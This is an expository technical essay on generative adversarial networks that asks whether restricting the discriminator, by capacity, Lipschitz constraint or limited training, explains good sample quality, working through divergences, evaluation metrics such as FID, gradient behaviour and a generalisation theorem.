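# Does a restricted discriminator explain why GANs produce good samples?

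## How a GAN is trained and what has to be explained

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that together learn from a collection of real examples, most often images, to produce new ones. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a score, and it is trained to score real images higher and generated ones lower. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and for some years it produced the most realistic synthetic images of any method. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Researchers still disagree about why GANs did so well.

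Sample quality is hard to explain partly because the generator never receives a real image. It learns about real images only through the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to a generated image would raise the image's score. The quality of the samples therefore depends on which function the discriminator computes, but the standard theory of GANs describes a discriminator that can compute any function, which no actual network can do.

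### The alternating updates and the three losses

Training alternates between the two networks. In a discriminator step, the algorithm draws a small batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, then changes the discriminator's weights slightly so that its scores separate the two batches better. In a generator step, it holds the discriminator fixed, generates a fresh batch, and changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for *k* discriminator steps per generator step and used *k* = 1 in their experiments, which requires the least computation. They didn't train the discriminator to completion in every round because that would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, the discriminator would overfit to quirks of the training images.

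In the original version the score $D(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that $x$ is real. Write $p_{real}$ for the distribution of real images, $p_{gen}$ for the distribution of generated ones, and $z$ for the random input, so that $G(z)$ is a generated image. Both networks then work on a single quantity, the minimax loss, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

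$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

This loss gives the generator little help early in training, when its images are easy to spot and $D(G(z))$ is close to 0. The derivative of the generator's term with respect to the discriminator's raw output (the number before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1) is $-D(G(z))$, which is then close to 0 as well. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested a different loss for the generator, the non-saturating loss, and left the discriminator's loss as it was:

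$$\min_G \; -\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

Here the same derivative is $-(1-D(G(z)))$, which has nearly full strength exactly when the discriminator is most confident that the image is generated.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dropped the logarithms and the probabilities. Their discriminator, which they call a critic, can return any real number, and the Wasserstein loss is the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones:

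$$\min_G \max_{\|D\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The condition under the maximum is a Lipschitz constraint, which means that the scores of two images a distance $r$ apart may differ by at most $r$. Without some such limit, the maximum would be infinite whenever the average scores differ, because doubling every score doubles the difference between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the limit by clipping the discriminator's weights, and later methods use gradient penalties or spectral normalisation instead.

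### What an ideal discriminator would compute

Suppose the generator is fixed and the discriminator may be any function with values between 0 and 1. The minimax loss is then an integral over all possible images:

$$\int \big[\, p_{real}(x)\log D(x) + p_{gen}(x)\log(1-D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

Because $D$ may be any function, its value at one image puts no limit on its value at any other, and one can maximise the expression in brackets separately for each $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{real}(x)/D(x) = p_{gen}(x)/(1-D(x))$, and hence the optimal discriminator

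$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{real}(x)}{p_{real}(x)+p_{gen}(x)}$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets this formula as a conditional probability. If a fair coin toss determines whether an image is drawn from the real data or from the generator, $D^*(x)$ is the probability, given the image $x$, that it came from the real data.

Putting $D^*$ back into the minimax loss yields $-\log 4 + 2\,JS(p_{real}, p_{gen})$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence $JS$ compares each distribution with their even mixture $M = \tfrac12(p_{real}+p_{gen})$:

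$$JS(p_{real},p_{gen}) = \tfrac12 KL(p_{real}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 KL(p_{gen}\,\|\,M), \qquad KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \int P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,dx$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, and its largest value, $\log 2$, occurs when they do not overlap. So a generator that minimises the minimax loss against an ideal discriminator minimises this divergence, and reaches the minimum when it reproduces the real distribution. The non-saturating loss has the same optimal discriminator, but the generator's steps do not follow the slope of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The derivation also depends on being able to choose $D(x)$ separately for each image. A real network shares its weights across all images, so a change that corrects its score on one image shifts its scores on others.

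The Wasserstein loss has a parallel result. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(p_{real},p_{gen}) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing real mass with generated mass. For images, $\|x-y\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their pixel values. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality turns this minimum over pairings into a maximum over functions:

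$$W_1(p_{real},p_{gen}) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{gen}}[f(x)]$$

which is the discriminator's half of the Wasserstein loss. If the constraint allows slopes up to $K$ instead of 1, the maximum is $K \cdot W_1$, a mere change of scale.

Zhao uses two point masses on a line to show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $W_1$ can behave very differently. Suppose every real data point is 0 and every generated one is $t$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every nonzero $t$, whereas $W_1$ is $|t|$, which shrinks as the generated points approach 0. For positive $t$, the score $f(x) = -x$ attains the maximum that defines $W_1$.

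Both results encourage the view that a GAN works by minimising the distance that an optimal discriminator would compute, which can be called the divergence interpretation of GANs. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged a gap between this view and their algorithm. Their argument assumes that some setting of the network's weights attains the maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, which they call "a pretty strong assumption".

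### What counts as a good sample

A generator's images may look wrong, which is a failure of fidelity, or they may look right but cover only a small part of the real data, which is a failure of diversity. An extreme loss of diversity is called mode collapse. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes its worst form, in which the generator outputs the same point for every random input. Tests with human judges mostly measure fidelity. In that paper, annotators correctly distinguished generated handwritten digits from real ones 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a generator that produced only a small set of perfect digits could do about as well.

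Salimans and colleagues also proposed an automatic measure, the Inception Score. It feeds each generated image $x$ to Inception, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, and obtains a probability $p(y|x)$ for each category $y$. The score is

$$\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, KL(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

where $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y|x)$ over all generated images. It is high when the classifier is confident about each single image and the images as a whole spread over many categories, and it runs from 1 to 1,000. Real data appear nowhere in the formula, and that leads to trouble. A generator with exactly one convincing picture per category would get a perfect score, and according to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), the score favours a model that simply stores its training images. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception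 Score*, scored the same 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with two versions of the classifier that were almost equally accurate. One version gave a result 11.5% higher than the other, enough to account for some of the improvements that researchers had announced.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, does use real data, and it has become the standard measure. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, take the activations of Inception's last pooling layer for the real images and for 50,000 generated ones. They compute the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of each set, treat both sets as Gaussian, and measure the distance between the Gaussians:

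$$FID = \|m_{real}-m_{gen}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_{real}+C_{gen}-2(C_{real}C_{gen})^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues corrupted face photographs in steps with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, FID rose steadily, while the Inception Score wavered, stayed flat or fell. FID is a kind of Wasserstein distance, but it differs from the $W_1$ in the Wasserstein loss. FID compares two Gaussians fitted in a classifier's feature space, while $W_1$ compares the full distributions in pixel space, so a GAN could do well on one and badly on the other.

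Recent work has found many problems with FID. It depends only on a mean and a covariance, and Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, adjusted 512 images of pure noise until those two statistics matched ImageNet's. The images still looked like noise but got an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. Ordinary GAN training would not produce such images, so the result mostly shows that a low FID does not rule out bad samples.

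The fault that matters more for GANs is that FID combines fidelity and diversity into one number. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 real ImageNet photographs compared with the whole training set of 1.2 million. That score would count as very strong for a generative model, and a generator that had memorised those 10,000 photographs and could produce nothing else would get the same one. Two older measures, precision and recall, assess fidelity and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. Vashist and colleagues find these unreliable as well, because the neighbourhoods that define "close" are so large that visibly damaged images still count as close.

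Small differences in FID are especially hard to trust. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) points out that FID changes with the number of images, enough to affect comparisons between models, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that the resizing method or JPEG compression can change it too. FID can also differ from human judgement. According to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), classifiers learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice at once. On face images, FID has underrated diffusion models relative to human viewers, according to the findings surveyed in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026).

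### Three ways to restrict a discriminator

A discriminator can be restricted in at least three ways, and much of the argument about GANs depends on which one applies. It may have limited representational capacity, meaning that a network of its size and architecture cannot express certain functions whatever its weights. It may be subject to a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how quickly its score can change as its input changes. Or it may be training-limited, meaning that it could express a better function without violating any constraint, but training stops after too few gradient steps to find it.

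A toy case shows how these differ. Suppose the data are single numbers, half at −1 and half at +1, and the generator has collapsed, so that every sample it produces is 0.

A linear score, $D(x) = ax + b$, gives the real and generated data the same average score, $b$, however steep the slope $a$ and however long the training. Using the linear score in the minimax loss does not help, since the best value it can reach is $-\log 4$, the value for a discriminator that returns ½ everywhere. To separate the two, the discriminator would have to score both ends higher than the middle, which no linear function can do.

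If the discriminator can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, it can use the score $D(x) = |x|$, which is 1 on all the real data and 0 on the generated data. The gap is then 1, which equals $W_1$ because all of the mass has to move a distance of 1. This discriminator easily detects the collapse, but the slope limit restricts the size of the gap. With the real data at ±0.01, the gap would be 0.01, whereas an unrestricted classifier would separate real from generated data perfectly in either case.

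The last example is a large network with no cap on its slope, started from small random weights and stopped after a few steps. It could express $|x|$ or $1000|x|$, but its scores are still nearly constant and the gap is close to 0. Unlike the linear score, it can widen the gap with more steps, and unlike the smooth score, it has no limit on how wide the gap can get. The function it computes when training stops depends on the starting weights, the learning rate, and the kinds of function that gradient steps reach early.

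In practice the three restrictions occur together. The original Wasserstein GAN used a network of fixed size, clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, and took five discriminator steps per generator step. Clipping alone imposes two of the restrictions, because it caps the discriminator's slope and, as *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) notes, also excludes some of the functions that the cap would allow.

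How much and how fast the discriminator is trained can matter a great deal, even when nothing else about it changes. Heusel and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on photographs of bedrooms, first with the usual five discriminator steps per generator step and then with one discriminator step at three times the learning rate. The generator's learning rate was the same in both, and the best FID fell from 20.5 to 9.5. The comparison is imperfect because they matched the runs by computing time, and taking fewer discriminator steps leaves time for more generator steps. Still, better samples after a change to a Lipschitz constraint do not show that the constraint itself caused the improvement, because the change may have affected how well the discriminator trains.

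Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a course on the theory of deep learning, calls the availability of an optimal discriminator for every generator a "powerful, unrealistic assumption". The theory assumes an unrestricted discriminator, but real discriminators are restricted in up to three ways at once. These restrictions could be an imperfection that GANs happen to tolerate. A more ambitious explanation is that they make GANs work, because a discriminator that could be any function would give the generator nothing useful to follow. The question is whether that explanation is correct.

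## The explanation as an argument, and its first premise: an unrestricted discriminator is no guide

The explanation combines several claims from different papers, and it is easier to test when laid out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. A discriminator that can be any function can separate real images from generated ones perfectly, so its loss cannot rank generators by quality.
2. A restricted discriminator defines a distance between distributions that a finite number of images is enough to estimate.
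3. When that distance is small, the generated samples are good.
4. The discriminators that people actually train are restricted in this way.
5. GAN training lowers that distance.

Therefore, GANs produce good samples because their discriminators are restricted.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) state a version of the first premise and prove the second in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. They prove that the Jensen-Shannon divergence and $W_1$ between two distributions can differ greatly from the values computed on finite samples, and that this gap disappears when discriminators are limited to networks with a bounded number of parameters. They do not hold the third premise, and warn that the distance given by these limited discriminators can be close to zero for two very different distributions. Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) defend the third premise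 in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*. In their view, a restricted discriminator gives a "much better" objective than the ideal divergence, not just an estimate that is easier to compute. A convolutional discriminator, for example, may overlook small distortions of shape and still detect blur.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) supports the fourth premise. It concludes that several GAN methods already use a set of discriminators large enough to tell distributions apart and small enough to generalise from finite data. On the fifth premise, *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?* (Elnekave and Weiss, 2025) reports that Wasserstein GANs do minimise a Wasserstein distance, but its form depends heavily on the discriminator's architecture.

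"Restriction" has more than one meaning in these papers. Arora and colleagues bound the number of parameters, which limits representational capacity. The theory of the Wasserstein GAN requires a Lipschitz constraint, which a network of any size can satisfy. The argument works only if a single kind of restriction makes premises 2 to 5 all true, so a theorem about small networks and an experiment on smooth ones cannot simply be combined to support it.

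The first premise is meant to rule out a simpler account, on which GANs work because they approximate the ideal discriminator and the limits of real networks only cause errors. Defenders of the premise apply it to the gradient as well as the loss. The loss should be lower for better generators, but the generator's weights change only according to the gradient, and a discriminator could give a useful loss without a useful gradient, or the reverse.

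### Two points on a line

The simplest example is Zhao's pair of point masses, with every real data point at 0 and every generated one at $t$. $W_1$ is then $|t|$, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every nonzero $t$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their even mixture $M$. Each distribution has mass 1 at its own point, where $M$ has ½, so both KL divergences are $\log(1/\tfrac12) = \log 2$. A generator whose points are 0.001 from the data therefore has the same divergence as one whose points are 1,000 away.

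The optimal discriminators differ too. With no restriction, the best discriminator for the minimax loss outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at $t$. The loss does not depend on its values anywhere else, because neither distribution has mass there. The discriminator can therefore be flat around $t$, rise towards 0, or rise away from 0, and still be optimal. The generator's update depends on the slope at $t$, which the loss does not determine.

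Suppose instead that the discriminator's slope can be at most 1 in size. Its score at 0 can then exceed its score at $t$ by at most $|t|$, and it reaches that maximum only if its slope has size 1 everywhere in between. A generated point at $t$ therefore gets a push of strength 1 towards 0, however far away it is.

### Why images resemble the two points

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue that image distributions behave in the same way as single points because they occupy very thin sets. For example, a generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values. Varying 100 numbers can move the image in at most 100 independent directions, so the possible outputs form something like a 100-dimensional surface inside a 12,288-dimensional space. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, for networks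 built from the usual layers, the set of outputs has zero volume if the random input has fewer dimensions than the image. There is no such proof for real images, but they cite strong evidence that photographs also concentrate near a low-dimensional surface.

Two thin surfaces may cross, but they almost never coincide over a stretch. Two curves on a sheet of paper, for example, usually cross at isolated points, and the slightest random shift would separate any segment they shared. Arjovsky and Bottou prove more generally that if each surface receives an arbitrarily small random shift, then with probability 1 their intersection contains none of the mass of either distribution.

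So some discriminator outputs 1 on practically every real image and 0 on practically every generated one, and is flat around nearly all of them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close together the two surfaces lie. Both divergences would take their worst possible values even if the generated images looked perfect to a person.

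The way computers store photographs is enough to cause this. A photograph with 8 bits per colour has only 256 values for each colour of each pixel, while a generator's raw output varies continuously. A discriminator that checked only whether every value was one of those 256 would practically never make a mistake, but its scores would have nothing to do with what the images look like.

Finite training sets make separation easier still, because their images are isolated points. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes vanishing gradients as an inevitable consequence of computing the loss on finite samples. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2020), Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar doubt that restricting the discriminator explains the success of GANs, but they accept the first premise because training sets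 are finite, and they make it one half of what they call the "GAN-dilemma".

### A discriminator trained against a frozen generator

A flat discriminator gives the generator no gradient, and an almost perfect one gives it almost none. Arjovsky and Bottou quantify this for the minimax loss. Suppose the discriminator's values and slopes together differ from those of the perfect discriminator by less than $\varepsilon$. Then the gradient with respect to the generator's weights is smaller than

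$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generated images respond to a change in those weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is $M/99$. This is a serious problem for the divergence interpretation. The minimax loss approximates the Jensen-Shannon divergence only if the discriminator is close to optimal, and that is exactly when the generator can no longer learn from it.

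They tested the prediction on DCGAN, an early GAN built from convolutional networks, after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its error quickly fell towards 0, and its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the samples were already very good. The minimax gradient that the generator would have received also shrank, in one case by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

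The experiment supports the claim about the loss as well as the one about the gradient. Generators trained for one pass and for 25 passes produce images of very different quality, yet a well-trained discriminator's error approaches 0 against both. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, since the discriminator was an ordinary finite network. But the generator was frozen, whereas in normal training it changes after every one or few discriminator steps, so the discriminator never gets thousands of steps against the same generator. The experiment therefore shows how low the discriminator's error would fall if it had that much time.

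### A gradient that contains no information

A different loss or a larger learning rate might compensate for vanishing gradients, because the problem is their size. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, identify a separate problem with the gradient's direction, which they call gradient uninformativeness. An unrestricted discriminator's best value at an image depends only on the densities of real and generated images at that exact image. If a generated image has no real images in its immediate neighbourhood, neither the discriminator's values around it nor their slope contains any information about the real data.

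This can happen even when the divergence measures quality well. Suppose the data can take only the values 0 and 1, and 90% of the real data but only 10% of the generated data are 0. The two distributions overlap completely, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.37, well below its maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It falls steadily as the generator's proportions approach the real ones. The optimal discriminator returns 0.9 at 0 and 0.1 at 1. But the loss does not constrain its values between those points, so the slope at 1 could have either sign, and a generator that learns by making small changes to its samples gets no reliable direction.

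Zhou and colleagues then do the same for $W_1$. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula requires the discriminator's slope to stay within 1 everywhere. They prove that $W_1$ is unchanged under a weaker condition, which requires only that the score of a real image exceed the score of a generated image by at most the distance between the two. Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment and the generated data along a parallel segment one unit to the left. A function that is 1 on the real segment and 0 on the generated one satisfies the weaker condition and attains the correct $W_1$, which is 1. Its values elsewhere are arbitrary, so its gradient at the generated points need not direct them right, toward the real data.

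This example is a problem for any explanation of GANs that relies only on the distance they minimise. Two discriminators can compute the same sensible distance while only one of them gives the generator a usable gradient.

### How a Lipschitz constraint repairs the gradient

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty to the discriminator's loss, proportional to the square of the discriminator's Lipschitz constant $k$, which is its steepest slope anywhere. The penalty can be added to any loss that pushes scores up on real images and down on generated ones and meets some mild conditions on its curvature. The Wasserstein loss and the original GAN's discriminator loss both qualify.

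Their proof has two steps. First, at the optimum, every generated image $x$ that lies outside the real distribution has a partner $y$ whose score differs from its own by the full amount that the slope allows, $k\|y-x\|$. Otherwise the discriminator could lower its loss by moving the score of $x$ a little further. If the real and generated images do not overlap, $x$ has a real image among its partners, with a higher score. Second, consider the straight line from $x$ to that real image. The score has to rise by $k\|y-x\|$ over a distance of $\|y-x\|$, and it can never rise faster than $k$ per unit. So it must rise at exactly the rate $k$ all the way. Since no slope can be steeper than $k$ in any direction, the gradient at $x$ points straight along the line:

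$$\nabla f(x) = k\,\frac{y-x}{\|y-x\|}$$

The discriminator therefore pushes every such generated image towards some real image. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the game has only one equilibrium, in which the generated distribution equals the real one and the discriminator is constant.

One test of the gradient's direction used ten photographs from CIFAR-10 as the real data and ten fixed noise images as the generated data. Adding larger and larger multiples of the gradient to a noise image gradually turned it into one of the photographs. In toy experiments without a constraint on the discriminator, the gradients looked random and changed with the training settings.

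The theorem does not establish that the samples will look good. The push leads towards a real image along a straight line in pixel space, and the midpoint of such a line between two photographs is a double exposure. The image-generation results do not settle the matter either. FID on CIFAR-10 ranged from 15.64 to 18.35 across six losses, with the Wasserstein loss the worst. All six runs used the penalty to impose the constraint, so the comparison measures the effect of the choice of loss, not how much the constraint contributes.

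### Discriminators that become too steep

An unrestricted discriminator can also fail by being too steep. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) noted that the derivative of the optimal discriminator can be unbounded or even impossible to compute. A 2026 paper, *On the Lipschitz Regularity of Optimal Discriminators*, links this to mode collapse. It proves that the optimal discriminator's Lipschitz constant grows without bound in regions where the generator puts almost no mass compared with the real data. According to the paper, this makes the generator's updates unstable.

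A one-dimensional case makes the effect visible. Let the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a partly collapsed generator produce a normal distribution with the same mean and a smaller standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimal discriminator's raw output is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, and its slope at $x$ is

$$x\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

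A typical generated point lies about $\sigma$ from the centre, where the slope is roughly $1/\sigma$, or about 10 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 for $\sigma = 0.01$. The discriminator's push on the generated points therefore gets stronger as the generator collapses.

In this example the push has the right direction, since it spreads the samples towards the data that the generator misses. But it can be too strong, because a step size that suits a generator that has not collapsed would move a collapsed one much too far. This is a separate objection to the unrestricted discriminator from the complaint that its gradients are uninformative. The paper presents the result as a new reason to use gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, both of which limit the slope. It also shows that a condition on the generator alone, about the region its samples cover, is enough to keep the slope bounded. A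 generator that covers the data well would then not need a restricted discriminator for this purpose.

### Adding noise instead of restricting the discriminator

Even if an unrestricted discriminator is no guide, restricting it may not be the only remedy. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. The noise spreads the thin surface on which each set of images lies into a cloud, and the two clouds overlap.

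In the two-point case, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ turns the points into bell curves centred on 0 and $t$. The optimal discriminator's raw output is then a straight line with slope $-t/\sigma^2$, so its gradient points from $t$ towards 0. The discriminator's size, slope and training are all unrestricted, yet its gradient is informative. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two curves also shrinks smoothly as $t$ approaches 0.

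Arjovsky and Bottou point out that the divergence between noisy distributions depends on how much noise one adds, so it is not a property of the images themselves. If $\sigma$ is small compared with $t$, the curves barely overlap and the minimax gradient vanishes again. Still, the first premise is true only of an unrestricted discriminator that gets clean images.

### The objection from the non-saturating loss

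The theorem on vanishing gradients concerns the minimax loss, but GANs in practice mostly use the non-saturating loss, which can succeed where the analysis predicts failure. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the example of two parallel lines, one real and one generated, for which the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ and gives no gradient. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) trained a non-saturating GAN on this example, and the generated line moved onto the real one.

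Arjovsky and Bottou had anticipated part of the objection. They agree that the non-saturating gradient need not vanish, and prove that, against an optimal discriminator and for distributions with overlapping densities, it follows the slope of

$$KL(p_{gen}\,\|\,p_{real}) - 2\,JS(p_{gen},p_{real})$$

The second term has the wrong sign, since lowering the whole expression favours a larger Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first term is very large when the generator produces unrealistic images and small when it fails to produce some real ones, which would fit a generator with good fidelity and poor diversity.

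They predict instability when the distributions are thin and misaligned. If the discriminator differs from the perfect one by random noise that is independent at every image, the non-saturating updates have infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption and turn to the frozen DCGAN for support. As the discriminator improved, the non-saturating gradients grew and became noisier, and updates that used them made the samples noticeably worse. The exception was a DCGAN that had already converged.

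The two-point case shows why both sides have evidence. For any given discriminator, the minimax and non-saturating losses both push a generated image in the direction in which the discriminator's raw output rises fastest, and they differ only in how strongly they push. With the generated point at $t = 1$, the raw output can be modeled as a straight line, $a(\tfrac12 - x)$, which gets steeper as $a$ increases during training.

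| Steepness $a$ | $D$ at the generated point | Minimax push towards 0 | Non-saturating push towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 20 |

The minimax push vanishes and the non-saturating push grows, as in the DCGAN experiment. Both point the right way only because the raw output is a straight line. If the discriminator were one of the equally optimal functions that are flat around $t$, both pushes would be exactly 0, because any choice of loss only rescales the discriminator's slope, which is 0 there.

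*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses this two-point game with a straight-line discriminator, when both networks learn together under the non-saturating loss. Even in the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, the generated point circles the real one and approaches it extremely slowly, at a logarithmic rate.

Zhou and colleagues reply to Fedus and colleagues that the original GAN is not guaranteed to converge when its discriminator is optimal, whichever loss the generator uses. This is correct, and it is compatible with the successful parallel-lines experiment, whose discriminator was not the unrestricted optimum. The experiment therefore leaves the first premise intact as a claim about ideal discriminators, but it weakens the diagnosis people drew from that premise, because real GANs need not have the ideal discriminator's faults. The experiment's discriminator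 had a single hidden layer, was trained for five steps per generator step and had no cap on its slope, so its gradient was useful without a Lipschitz constraint.

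## The distance that a restricted discriminator measures

According to the second premise, a restricted discriminator defines a distance between distributions that a finite number of images is enough to estimate. Arora and colleagues gave this distance its name and proved the premise for networks of bounded size. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that a discriminator can compute, each with values between 0 and 1, and suppose that $1-D$ is in the set whenever $D$ is. The distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is the largest gap in average score that any function in the set achieves:

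$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal F} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)] \,\big|$$

When $\mathcal F$ contains exactly the functions that one network architecture can express, $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the neural net distance. To cover the other losses, Arora and colleagues pass the scores through a concave function $\phi$:

$$d_{\mathcal F,\phi}(\mu,\nu) = \max_{D\in\mathcal F} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[\phi(1-D(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\phi(D(x))\big] \Big) - 2\phi(\tfrac12)$$

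The last term makes the distance 0 when no function in the set does better than returning ½ everywhere. With $\phi(t)=t$, the distance is the same as in the first formula. With $\phi=\log$, it is the discriminator's half of the minimax loss plus $\log 4$.

Larger sets give the ideal distances. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1 and $\phi=\log$, the formula gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $\mathcal F$ contains every 1-Lipschitz function and $\phi(t)=t$, it gives $W_1$, provided the scores can be any real numbers. Adding functions to a set never lowers the maximum, so a set of 1-Lipschitz networks gives a distance of at most $W_1$.

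### What a sample reveals about the ideal distances

A GAN is trained on a sample of real images, not their full distribution. Arora and colleagues study how far a distribution is from its own sample, using a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance $1/d$. When $d$ is large, nearly every point lies about 1 from the centre, and two independent points lie about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. They prove that for any sample size polynomial in $d$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the Gaussian and the sample is $\log 2$, its maximum, and $W_1$ is at least 1.1.

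The divergence is at its maximum because the Gaussian is continuous and puts no mass on any finite set of points. $W_1$ is large because a fresh point is almost always far from every sample point. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability that a fresh point lies within 1.2 of a given sample point is below $10^{-32}$. Even with $10^{31}$ sample points, almost all of the mass has to move at least 1.2 to reach one of them.

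So measuring $W_1$ against a sample can rank generators in the wrong order. A perfect generator has a $W_1$ of 0 to the true distribution but at least 1.1 to the training sample. A generator that has memorised the training sample has a $W_1$ of 0 to the sample but at least 1.1 to the true distribution. A generator that always outputs the centre point is about 1 from the sample, which is a better score than the perfect generator's. For photographs, the centre point would be a blurred average.

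Photographs lie near surfaces of far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, so the problem is less severe for them than for the Gaussian, but it still seems to occur. Huang and colleagues trained a generator without a discriminator, by minimising an approximate Wasserstein distance computed directly between small batches of real and generated images. The generator produced decent but blurry handwritten digits, and nothing meaningful when trained on CIFAR-10.

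Adding noise, as Arjovsky and Bottou proposed, does little to help here. Arora and colleagues prove that two noisy samples of size $m$ from the same Gaussian still have a Jensen-Shannon divergence above $\log 2 - 1/m$, as long as the typical length of the added noise is below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\log m}$.

### The generalisation theorem and its proof

The positive result of Arora and colleagues concerns discriminators with $p$ weights. They assume that the weight vector lies in a ball of radius 1, and that moving it by a distance $r$ changes the score of any image by at most $Lr$. This limits how sensitive the score is to the weights, whereas a Lipschitz constraint limits how sensitive it is to the image. They also assume that $\phi$ takes values between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and has a slope of at most $L_\phi$. Then there is a constant $c$ such that, with probability at least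 $1-e^{-p}$, the neural net distance between two samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between the distributions they came from, if each sample has at least

$$m = \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

images. Apart from constants, this is $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. The number of pixels does not appear. $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but it enters only through its logarithm.

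The proof has to account for training choosing the discriminator after seeing the images. For one discriminator fixed in advance, the probability that its average over $m$ images differs from the true average by $\varepsilon/4$ or more is at most $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/32\Delta^2)$, by Hoeffding's inequality. But training may find one of the rare discriminators with an error that large on these images, and there are infinitely many candidates.

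The proof therefore covers the ball of weight vectors with small balls of radius $\varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$. The logarithm of the number of small balls is proportional to $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of small balls times the failure probability for one discriminator is an upper bound on the probability that any centre has an error of $\varepsilon/4$ or more. Since the failure probability shrinks exponentially with $m$, a sample size proportional to $p$ is enough to make this bound smaller than $e^{-p}$.

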